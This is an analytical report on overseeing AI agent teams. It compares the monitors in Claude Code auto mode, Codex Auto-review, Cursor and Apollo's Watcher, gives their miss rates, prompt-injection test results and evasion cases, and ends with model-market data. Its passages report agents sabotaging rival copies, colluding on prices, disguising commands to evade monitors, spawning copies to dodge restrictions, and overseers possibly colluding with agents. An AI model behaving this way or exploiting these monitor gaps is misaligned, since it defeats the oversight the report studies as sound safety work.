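Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, that how individual agents respond to errors matters. They measured how each part of a team responded to errors in its input, then combined these measurements to predict how errors would travel through six kinds of workflow. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a regression that skipped this step.

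Some of the hub's filtering may be accidental, though. The framework teams had four agents, so if only one agent used the false claim, the share would be 25 percent. If the figures in the table are average shares of agents, in many runs even the worker with the false claim did not use it. The hub may never have called on that worker. A hub that doesn't call on a worker would miss its warnings as well as its mistakes.

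It is not clear that the hub needs the team's best model. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examines failures in four kinds of work, including research and programming, and attributes the fragility of teams mainly to the orchestrator, or hub. But when Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company, teams with a weak hub and strong workers did slightly better than the reverse. This was true for all three companies' models, though the differences were 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks, which could easily be chance. The stronger model may help most in whichever role has the harder work, planning or carrying out the individual tasks.

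A hospital can also put an overseer outside the team to read messages before they arrive. Xie and colleagues built one that splits each message into claims and blocks those that contradict facts it has already confirmed. For uncertain claims, they compared three policies under deliberate attacks.

| Policy | Runs that ended without the false claim | Tokens per safe, usable result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages, with no outside overseer | 32% | 12,700 |
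| Overseer passes uncertain claims on with a warning | 89% | 21,200 |
| Overseer verifies uncertain claims from hubs and similar roles | 93% | 30,800 |
| Overseer verifies every uncertain claim | 94% | 57,600 |

Checking only the hub's uncertain claims gave almost as much protection as checking every agent's, at about half the cost. The overseer used GPT-4o-mini and an even smaller model, so the work did not require a frontier model. However, the overseer could also consult a store of facts that the researchers had built, and a hospital would rarely have one as complete.

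### When the model is too weak for the team to help

A better team structure can't make up for a model that is too weak. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 89 command-line tasks. The larger teams added agents that tested and approved the work and could send it back.

| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
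|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 9.7% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.6% | 34.1% | 34.8% | 31.5% |

GPT-5-nano used the extra agents and sent work back more often than GPT-5-mini did, but the extra agents hardly increased the number of tasks it solved. GPT-5-mini's score rose by about five points with five agents, though part of that could be chance. Its score dropped again with seven agents, largely because many more attempts ran out of time. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.3-Codex in the five-agent team raised the score to 71.5 percent, a gain seven times as large as the largest gain from adding agents. These results and the 45 percent threshold suggest that teams help most when a model is neither very weak nor already good at the task.

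The agent that approved the final work rarely objected. With GPT-5-mini, it sent work back in only 19 of 257 runs, although the team failed on about two-thirds of its attempts. Some of the failed attempts ran out of time, so the approver may never have seen them. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents accept the way earlier ones framed the problem. Once the tester agrees with the agent that did the work, the approver has little reason to disagree with both. The researchers recommend instructing checkers to look for faults, but did not test whether that helps.

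### Peers without a manager

Without a hub, there is no central agent whose errors reach everyone, but no agent is responsible for weighing the others' evidence either. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that supported the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A group of peers may therefore overlook a patient's withdrawal of consent if only the scheduling agent knows about it.

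Telling agents to form a hierarchy did not help much either. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, with a prompt that let them organize themselves, one that prescribed roles, or one that made a single agent the chief executive. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. How well the agents combined their work depended more on the model's generation. However, the hierarchy existed mainly in the instructions. A hub that controls which messages the workers receive might have more effect.

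Peers did better at searching for software vulnerabilities, where one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Forty-five agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. Roughly half of the 266 were in parts of the code the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts both groups searched, the two groups found about the same number for the same amount of computation. The 45 agents reviewed one another's findings, but a separate, central arbiter decided which ones counted.

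Peers can also have conflicting goals. In another experiment, Anthropic told each of three copies of a model to translate the same program into a different language. None knew about the others. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end. In some of the runs that ended well, the agents asked for a person to intervene.

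Agents can also cooperate too readily. When three to eight agents competed as sellers, they agreed on minimum prices, and without a private channel they still matched prices through the public listings. A hospital that relies on agents to check one another has to consider both possibilities, although none of the agents in these experiments was assigned to oversee others. All of them were Claude models, often with identical prompts. Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less alike because they will have different makers and information.

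### Tiers in a medical system

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) organized a team of agents like a hospital's staff. One model picks the roles that a case needs, such as nurse, cardiologist or ethicist, and another assigns each role to one of three tiers. Every agent reports the case's risk level, its own confidence, its reasons and whether to escalate. One vote to escalate is normally enough, but the tier above can send the case back. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the decision.

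This system did better than the alternatives on four of five tests of medical safety. Removing the three agents in the bottom tier lowered its score the most, and removing the single agent at the top lowered it the least. This comparison is a little unfair because the bottom tier has more agents, but a second comparison also suggests that the bottom tier matters most. Putting the strongest models there worked nearly as well as using them in every tier, while putting the weakest there was clearly worse.

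This fits the earlier arithmetic for tiered overseers, in which extra spending helped most at the lowest tier. But the lowest tier handles every case, so putting a frontier overseer there would raise the cost in that example from 2 units per action to at least 20. Following the study's advice would therefore send far more of the checking to frontier models. The advice may not apply to overseers, though, because the agents in these tests mostly answered medical questions and did not monitor other agents.

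The system's agents often asked for a clinician's help even when they were more than 90 percent confident, usually because they had rated the risk as high or critical. An overseer that escalated only when its confidence was low would have missed many of these cases. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy in medical triage from 40 to 60 percent.

### From one team to many firms

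These experiments give a hospital group reason to divide work among its agents only when the parts are separate, to check the hub's messages especially carefully, and not to count a reviewer inside the team as an independent overseer. The systematic comparisons used nine agents at most, far fewer than the 1,000 that wrote Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They also mostly measured whether teams finished their tasks or repeated a planted claim, so they don't measure how often an overseer would miss a harmful action.

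Oversight of an economy of agents depends on choices that an experiment on a single team can't vary, such as whether different hospitals' hubs run on the same model. If they do, the same misreading of a drug order could start at every hospital's hub, and errors spread furthest from the hub.

Agents also exchange messages with agents at other firms. Under the spreading condition, a hub with four workers spreads a claim if 2β is greater than δ. If the hub also exchanges messages with the hubs of ten other firms, each with four workers and ten partner hubs of its own, ρ(A) rises from 2 to about 10.4. When β is 0.05, agents in an isolated team must drop a claim at least 10 percent of the time in each round to stop it from spreading, while agents in the connected network must drop it at least 52 percent of the time. A team that corrects its own errors well enough in a laboratory could therefore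 be part of a network in which errors still spread.

The experimenters could read every message and trace a false claim to its source. A hospital's overseer sees only the messages that the hospital's own agents send and receive. If agents from ten insurers make the same claim about a patient, the overseer can't tell whether all ten checked it or nine copied it from the tenth.

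## How deployed agents are overseen today

An overseer that must approve a deployed agent's actions before they run often has only seconds to decide, because the agent has to wait for its answer. Companies therefore tend to use small or mid-range models for this job, or strong models that do little reasoning. Overseers that review finished work can be the strongest models a company has. The best-documented examples of both kinds of overseer come from software development, where coding agents write programs and run commands on a developer's computer.

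### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as a preview in March 2026. It replaces the person who would otherwise approve each action with an overseer Anthropic calls the classifier. The steps below come from Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, except for the description of the classifier's two stages, which comes from Anthropic's March engineering post.

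1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, deny it or require a person's approval, usually without involving a model.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions. Developers can undo such edits with version control, which stores earlier versions of each file.
3. A fast filter checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, network requests and tasks for other agents. It answers yes or no in a single token (a word or part of a word), and its instructions are to block when in doubt.
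4. If the filter objects, the same model considers the same material again, and this time reasons before it decides.
5. If the model still objects, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to approve actions again.

Auto mode suspends any user rule that would allow almost every command, such as one that permits all Python scripts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were that broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. For many users, then, the classifier replaces very little oversight.

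In an unattended run, nobody is there to take over in the last step. Under the March design, the run ended after too many blocked actions. In the November version, the agent keeps working but can't carry out the blocked actions.

The classifier sees the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a file of standing instructions for the project. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see tool results, so text on a malicious web page can't influence it directly. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it caught fewer actions that went beyond the user's request. When given only the tool calls, it missed fewer of these actions than with its usual inputs, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked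 for.

When an agent delegates work, Anthropic's classifier checks the task before the helper starts, each action the helper takes, and then the helper's whole record and report. It also checks messages between agents before they arrive. Xie and colleagues planted false claims in agent teams and found that a similar arrangement worked best, although Anthropic's classifier looks for dangerous actions, not factual mistakes.

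### A mid-range overseer under central control

In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by November the default was Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line, while *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable as a model for the hardest technical problems. By default, then, a customer who runs Claude Code on Fable 5.2 has a weaker model checking a stronger one. Recent versions let the customer choose another model for the classifier.

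The agent's own model can also end up as its overseer. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, or a company's policy excludes it, the classifier falls back to the model the session is already using, except in Fable sessions, where it falls back to an Opus model. A company could therefore lose the separate overseer because of a policy unrelated to oversight.

Anthropic has also begun moving the check from the customer's computer to its own servers, where it runs as part of the agent's ordinary requests. If the server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. Anthropic can switch auto mode off from its servers, which returns new sessions to manual approval. Both responses are cautious, but they let one company affect all its customers at once. A fault at Anthropic could stall every unattended agent a hospital relies on.

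On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By November, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider. In organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data privacy, sessions instead start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

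In August, Anthropic also stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise and usage-based customers still pay when the classifier runs as a separate request, but not when the server runs the check within the agent's own request. A company that wants to sell a different overseer to Claude Code users must compete with one that most of them already have switched on at no extra charge.

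### Tests of auto mode

In March, Anthropic published its own results for 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

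The reasoning stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also released some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The filter missed 6.6 percent of the cases of overstepping, and the reasoning stage let through about another 10 percent. In the earlier hospital example, most of the missed harm got past the bottom tier, so extra spending on that tier helped more than extra spending on the filter would here.

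The 17 percent is also imprecise, since it comes from about nine of the 52 cases and has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code). The agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history, and the classifier treats the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good. The November documentation sets a strict standard for consent, under which a user who allows a force-push must also name the branch. Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for the same 52 cases, so the effect of this standard is unknown.

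In the August test described earlier, people refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89 percent. Anthropic paid for the 1,053 testers, and a research vendor recruited them and recorded their decisions. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. The August commands were chosen to be plainly dangerous, so the classifier's 11 percent miss rate doesn't show an improvement on March's 17 percent.

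In the detailed counts, testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that testers approved. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the total stopped from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent, or 943 of the 1,053. Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, so people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, as overseers made by different companies also tend to do.

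Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm of this kind, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

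Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier in a two-week pilot. It inserted artificial attacks into real coding records and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic doesn't say in its account who paid for the pilot.

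Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes, but Apollo also kept a separate set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. If the miss rate on this set also started at 12 percent, it would have fallen to about 8 percent (half of 12, plus 2 percent of 88), so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

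Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times.

| Agent | Successful attacks without the overseer | With the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The comparison is good evidence about the agents but weak evidence about auto mode. Claude models resisted nearly every attack without an overseer, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's overseer prevented about 69 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model that was not in the results, and it used its own browser connection instead of either company's. OpenAI had also released a newer version of its overseer by the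 time Anthropic published the comparison.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI built a similar overseer for Codex, its coding agent (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review, but when Codex requests an action outside it, a second agent decides whether to allow it.

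In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The overseer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three. If the hospital group's agents followed the same pattern, a model would review about 860 of their 12,000 actions each hour, and the agents would ask a person about four questions. One reviewer could answer those questions, whereas approving every action manually would take a hundred reviewers.

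In April 2026, the overseer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. This was a strong model, and Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models did better in their tests at detecting risk and understanding what the user wanted. A customer could also run Codex on GPT-5.4, in which case the agent and its overseer would be the same model. OpenAI announced in its release notes (2026) that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex on August 31 for users who sign in with ChatGPT, and recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement, so the overseer may now run on a newer model.

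Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's overseer sees much of what the agent has read and written. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation page, the overseer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the proposed action. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It doesn't see the agent's private reasoning.

Each choice has a drawback. Suppose a hospital's agent tries to cancel a scheduling job that it found by searching a list. OpenAI's overseer can read the list and check that the job belongs to the right department. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the list, so it can't check whether the agent found the job's number or made it up. But if someone has planted instructions in the list, they may reach OpenAI's overseer as well as the agent. Two overseers with such different inputs may make more varied mistakes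 than two that differ only in who trained them.

In OpenAI's own tests on artificial cases, the overseer denied 90.3 percent of actions that overstepped the user's request. It also denied 99.3 percent of attacks that used planted instructions to try to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure falls to 90.2 percent when the test includes deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues say the overseer mostly allowed those cases because they were not serious enough to deny. Human and automated attackers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. OpenAI warns that Auto-review is not a defence against an agent that hides its intentions, because it could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

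Codex stops its current turn after the overseer denies three actions in a row, or ten of the last fifty it reviewed. A user can approve one denied action for a retry, but the overseer reviews it again and may still deny it. Businesses can replace part of the default policy with their own, and their policy overrides an individual user's. OpenAI has published the policy and the software around the overseer as open source, so anyone can inspect or copy the rules, but the model that applies them remains OpenAI's.

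### What the laboratories use on their own agents

Inside OpenAI, a separate system reviews agents' work afterward. It covers 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic, and the remainder comes mostly from custom or local setups. When OpenAI announced the system, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most powerful models. It could read everything the agent saw, did and wrote, including its reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

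The system had caught agents disguising commands to get around monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had seen no sabotage or scheming. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system had reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions over five months, and that no real conversation had reached the highest severity level. The lack of such cases is reassuring only to the extent that the system would have detected them.

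Critics asked why OpenAI would use its latest model to watch copies of itself, since a model that began to scheme might also avoid reporting its copies. The researcher who had announced the system replied that collusion is a real concern and that OpenAI has to watch for it. The researcher still preferred the most powerful models as overseers, partly because the misbehaviour seen so far came mainly from agents too eager to finish a task. Several overseers, including older models, also check every session.

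Older models add some variety, but probably less than models from another company would, because they come from the same developer and may share data and training methods. One critic pointed out that small versions would be an even weaker safeguard, because OpenAI trains them to imitate the large ones and they might inherit the same bad goals. Older models can still help if each can raise an alert on its own.

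Another objection was that OpenAI had offered only weak evidence that the system works. The evidence was that the system had flagged everything employees reported on their own, plus further cases. But employees notice only what is visible to them, and an agent trying to avoid detection would hide what it was doing. The researcher answered that current agents reveal their plans in their reasoning, so the overseer should see an attempt at evasion before it succeeds. That defence requires access to the agent's reasoning, which an outside company usually can't get, and it would fail if future agents learned to hide their plans.

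OpenAI uses other overseers earlier in the process. *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses Auto-review for requests that cross the sandbox boundary. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that a model automatically reviews every pull request inside the company. OpenAI trained that reviewer as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it can share much of their training. OpenAI also accepted that the reviewer would catch slightly fewer faults so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

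Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan reduced the number of transcripts for Claude to review by 98 percent, but the search would have missed any case whose transcript lacked those signs. It took place months after some of the events and was not a routine check.

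### A thousand agents with two checks

In the experiment described earlier, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 proved Fermat's Last Theorem. A classifier checked each command and file edit beforehand, and an offline monitor checked them afterwards. This oversight was stricter than ordinary auto mode, which lets an agent edit project files without review.

The agents' environment also limited what they could do. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine without internet access, connected to the rest of the system only through a gateway. The gateway passed their requests to the model, the shared code and a shared database, where the agents claimed tasks and left one another notes. The agents used shell commands to reach the database, so the classifier could check those too.

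The agents wrote their proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so no AI overseer had to decide whether the mathematics was right. The classifier and the monitor only had to check how the agents behaved. The hospital group has no equivalent way to check drug orders, so its overseers would have to recognize a wrong dose as well as an unauthorized action.

This is the closest published case to the hospital group in size. Oversight was about as centralized as it could be, because Anthropic made the agents, ran the platform and controlled the checks. But the experiment lasted just over a day, on a task Anthropic had chosen and in an environment built to contain it. Its success shows that one company can run checks on 1,000 agents at once, though it provides little evidence of how well those checks would work on agents from several companies.

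### Overseers from other companies

Cursor makes a code editor whose agents can run on models from several developers. Its own overseer, also called Auto-review, is the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor wanted a small model because the agent has to wait for each verdict. The company tried many models and found that models that reasoned less were not always faster. A model that had difficulty interpreting the policy could take longer and still give a worse answer.

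In Cursor, allowlists and a sandbox handle most agent actions without the overseer. When the overseer does review an action, it can open files before deciding whether to block it. For example, it can read the script before the agent runs "python script.py", a command that may be harmless or destructive depending on the script's contents. The overseer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and the agent can often use the overseer's explanation to find another way. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of conversations in this mode.

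To test the overseer, Cursor labeled 6,122 actions from its employees' sessions and added artificial examples of dangerous ones. It ran the same cases repeatedly and tightened the policy when the verdict kept changing. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many dangerous actions the overseer missed, so readers can't weigh its low rate of interruptions against its safety. They also don't name the model or its maker, which may be Cursor itself or a frontier developer.

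Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical description for customers, describes the company's overseer, which works with both Claude Code and Codex. About 60 built-in rules settle the obvious cases, and a small, fast model scores the rest. A second model reviews anything the first can't confidently approve, using more of the session, the first model's assessment and the user's recent decisions. Depending on the score, Watcher allows the action, blocks it or asks the developer.

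Other models periodically review a whole stretch of work in the background, looking for patterns such as an agent drifting from its task. These models can be more capable because nobody is waiting for their results. If they find a problem, Watcher can insert a suggestion into the agent's instructions.

Apollo argues that an independent product can avoid the blind spots that an agent shares with an overseer from the same company. In its experience, GPT models tend to be too suspicious and Claude models too trusting of their own reasoning, though it gives no figures. Apollo's customers can choose a different model for each stage, such as Google's Gemini Flash for the quick check and Claude Sonnet for the full one.

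Apollo's Watcher is an independent product, but it relies on other companies' models to judge agents' actions. A customer can run Watcher on its own servers, but the default setup requires paid access to models from Anthropic and Google. Watcher also supports OpenAI's models. Suppose a hospital uses Claude Code with auto mode and adds Watcher with the models in Apollo's example. A Claude model proposes the action, another Claude model checks it for auto mode, and a third conducts Watcher's fuller review. The hospital has hired a second company but has not added a second model family for the hardest decisions. It could choose a GPT model for the full review, but someone there would have to know to check for the overlap.

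Apollo also has close ties to the companies whose agents it checks. It tested auto mode for Anthropic, and it works with teams at Anthropic and OpenAI to make Watcher compatible with their own overseers. This work gives Apollo useful knowledge of those products, but also a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

### Who controls each part

The four products differ more in who sets the rules than in who supplies the judgment.

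| Product | Overseer's model | Where the agent comes from | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | Anthropic | Anthropic, with additions by the customer |
| Codex Auto-review | GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, with a section that businesses can replace |
| Cursor Auto-review | A small model, not named | Cursor, using models from several developers | Cursor, alongside allowlists |
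| Watcher | The customer's choice, with defaults from Anthropic and Google | Anthropic or OpenAI | Apollo, unless the customer's administrators change them |

In the three products whose models are known, every default overseer comes from a frontier developer, though not always from its strongest line. Oversight in these products is therefore more concentrated by company than by model. A university or a small firm could in principle supply a cheap overseer, but a frontier developer already has small and mid-range models and can build one into the agent it sells.

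The customer has more influence over the rules. With Watcher, a hospital's security team can write one policy for Claude Code and Codex and prevent individual staff from changing it. The team can also see every session from both agents in one place, which neither built-in overseer offers. An independent company may therefore be useful even when it rents its models, because the hospital's policy and records would otherwise be split between two developers.

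We can't tell from these examples how common each arrangement is. Companies publish descriptions of systems they are proud of or want to sell, and a bank that oversees its agents with an open-weight model on its own computers has little reason to announce it. The published figures are also hard to compare. Cursor's overseer blocks 4 percent of the actions it reviews and OpenAI's blocks about 1 percent, but the companies select different actions for review.

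Coding is also unusually well suited to automated oversight. In OpenAI's example, a sandbox contained 93 percent of the actions, and version control can reverse many mistakes. But a hospital's drug order or insurance claim affects someone outside the computer as soon as an agent sends it. If half of the hospital group's 12,000 hourly actions needed review, its overseers would have to make 6,000 decisions an hour, about seven times as many as if only 7 percent needed review, as in OpenAI's example. That volume would make cheap models more attractive, even though the mistakes would be more serious.

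A coding agent usually works for one developer who has recently told it what to do, so its overseer can compare each action with that request. Even so, Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes in judging whether the developer had consented to an action. A hospital billing agent that works overnight from standing instructions may have no recent request. Its overseer would have to infer consent from hospital policy and the patient's record, and no published test measures how well these models can do that.

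## Market data on who supplies models and overseers

Market data, unlike descriptions of individual products, can show how many companies use each arrangement for models, but they show hardly anything about overseers. US businesses mostly pay two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, while programmers who reach models through a routing service send most of their tokens to open-weight ones. How far either pattern extends to oversight depends on who makes the overseers, how companies sell them and what information the overseers need.

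### Who businesses pay

Ramp, which processes card and invoice payments for companies, publishes a monthly index of AI adoption. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 percent of the businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI.

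Anthropic reached this position quickly. Less than 1 percent of businesses had adopted it in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). In October 2025 the share was 14.3 percent, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*.

| Month | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic | Concentration index for the two |
|---|---|---|---|
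| April 2025 | about 32% | about 8% | about 6,800 |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | 5,921 |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | 5,005 |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | 5,012 |

The last column treats the two companies as the whole market and counts each paying business once per supplier. Its current value is close to 5,000, the lowest possible, so the two companies now have almost equal numbers of customers. Together they reach far more businesses than they did in 2025. The percentages can't be used to calculate an index for the whole market, because one business can pay several developers.

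The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) also points out that the index tracks which companies pay a developer, not how much they spend. By Kharazian's figures, the median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1 percent spend a median of $10,200. That 1 percent, which would be about 850 companies in a sample of 85,000, provides 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and consists largely of venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Their preferences probably influence what the developers build, including overseers, much more than a hospital's do.

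Most of the money also goes to the strongest models. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October, up from 67.7 percent in September. This could change as AI spreads beyond programming. Customer service departments made up 13.3 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8 percent in June. Kharazian expects these departments to prefer cheaper, faster models.

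Estimates of total spending are less useful here because they don't show who supplies oversight. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) puts companies' spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's figure. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits when the market looks large.

### Where the tokens go

OpenRouter gives programmers access to models from dozens of developers through one interface. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31 percent of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 percent in the week of November 23, 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. If they received 74 percent of the spending for 22 percent of the tokens, they cost about ten times as much per token as open-weight models.

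In OpenRouter's rankings for the week of October 19, DeepSeek received 26.5 percent of requests, Google 20.1, OpenAI 18.5, Z.ai 10.7, Anthropic 5.5 and Qwen 4.7. With the smaller developers included, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is about 1,630. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Market concentration seems to have changed little in a year, although the leaders have changed completely. In a 2025 OpenRouter ranking, xAI had 28.6 percent of tokens, Google 19.6, Anthropic 13.2 and DeepSeek 5.4, and the concentration index was about 1,570. The comparison is rough because the 2025 ranking counts tokens and the current one counts requests. By tokens, the current index may be higher. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜* (2026), a weekly ranking, puts four DeepSeek models at 35.9 percent of tokens in the week to November 1, which alone contributes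 almost 1,290 points.

One of those models, dated October 17, accounted for a quarter of all tokens that week. Programmers could switch to it without changing their code because DeepSeek kept the same access point. If a hospital's overseer used that access point, a different model could start judging the hospital's agents before anyone there had tested it.

A developer's market share also shows less about its control when its models are open-weight. The number of providers running models on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 over the year, and many of them can host the same open-weight model. Every copy of DeepSeek's model would share any blind spot it has, but DeepSeek can't withdraw the copies or read the traffic to them, whereas Anthropic could do both with Claude. Oversight built on open-weight models would therefore be less concentrated among companies than the index suggests.

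OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. A company that uses only Claude doesn't need one. OpenRouter acknowledges that it isn't the whole market.

This difference in customers helps explain why the two sets of data disagree. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of OpenAI's or Anthropic's business customers to Chinese models, although Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models had led OpenRouter in call volume for 30 weeks. Even within OpenRouter, the ranking depends on whether it counts requests or spending. Anthropic had about a quarter as many requests as Google in October, but EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google did not lead Anthropic in spending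 in 2026 until November 30.

The data also conflict about how much work agents do unattended, which affects how much automated oversight companies need. OpenRouter attributes 79 percent of November's tokens to customers whose accounts behave like agents. But *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that the share of businesses' tokens used on Sundays fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Agents working around the clock would push the Sunday share towards 14.3 percent, or one day in seven. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

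Both can be right, because OpenRouter's label describes how an account behaves, and a person may still be watching that account. Weekday use also doesn't show that anyone reads each action. An employee who starts twenty agents on Monday morning is at work while they run but can't review everything they do.

### The open-weight gap

Open-weight models are months behind closed ones, not years, so a hospital that wants a capable overseer may not have to rent one from a frontier developer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each major open-weight release and the first time a public closed model had reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1.

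The gap has not clearly narrowed in two years. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3, including the 29 days since its release, during which no better open-weight model appeared.

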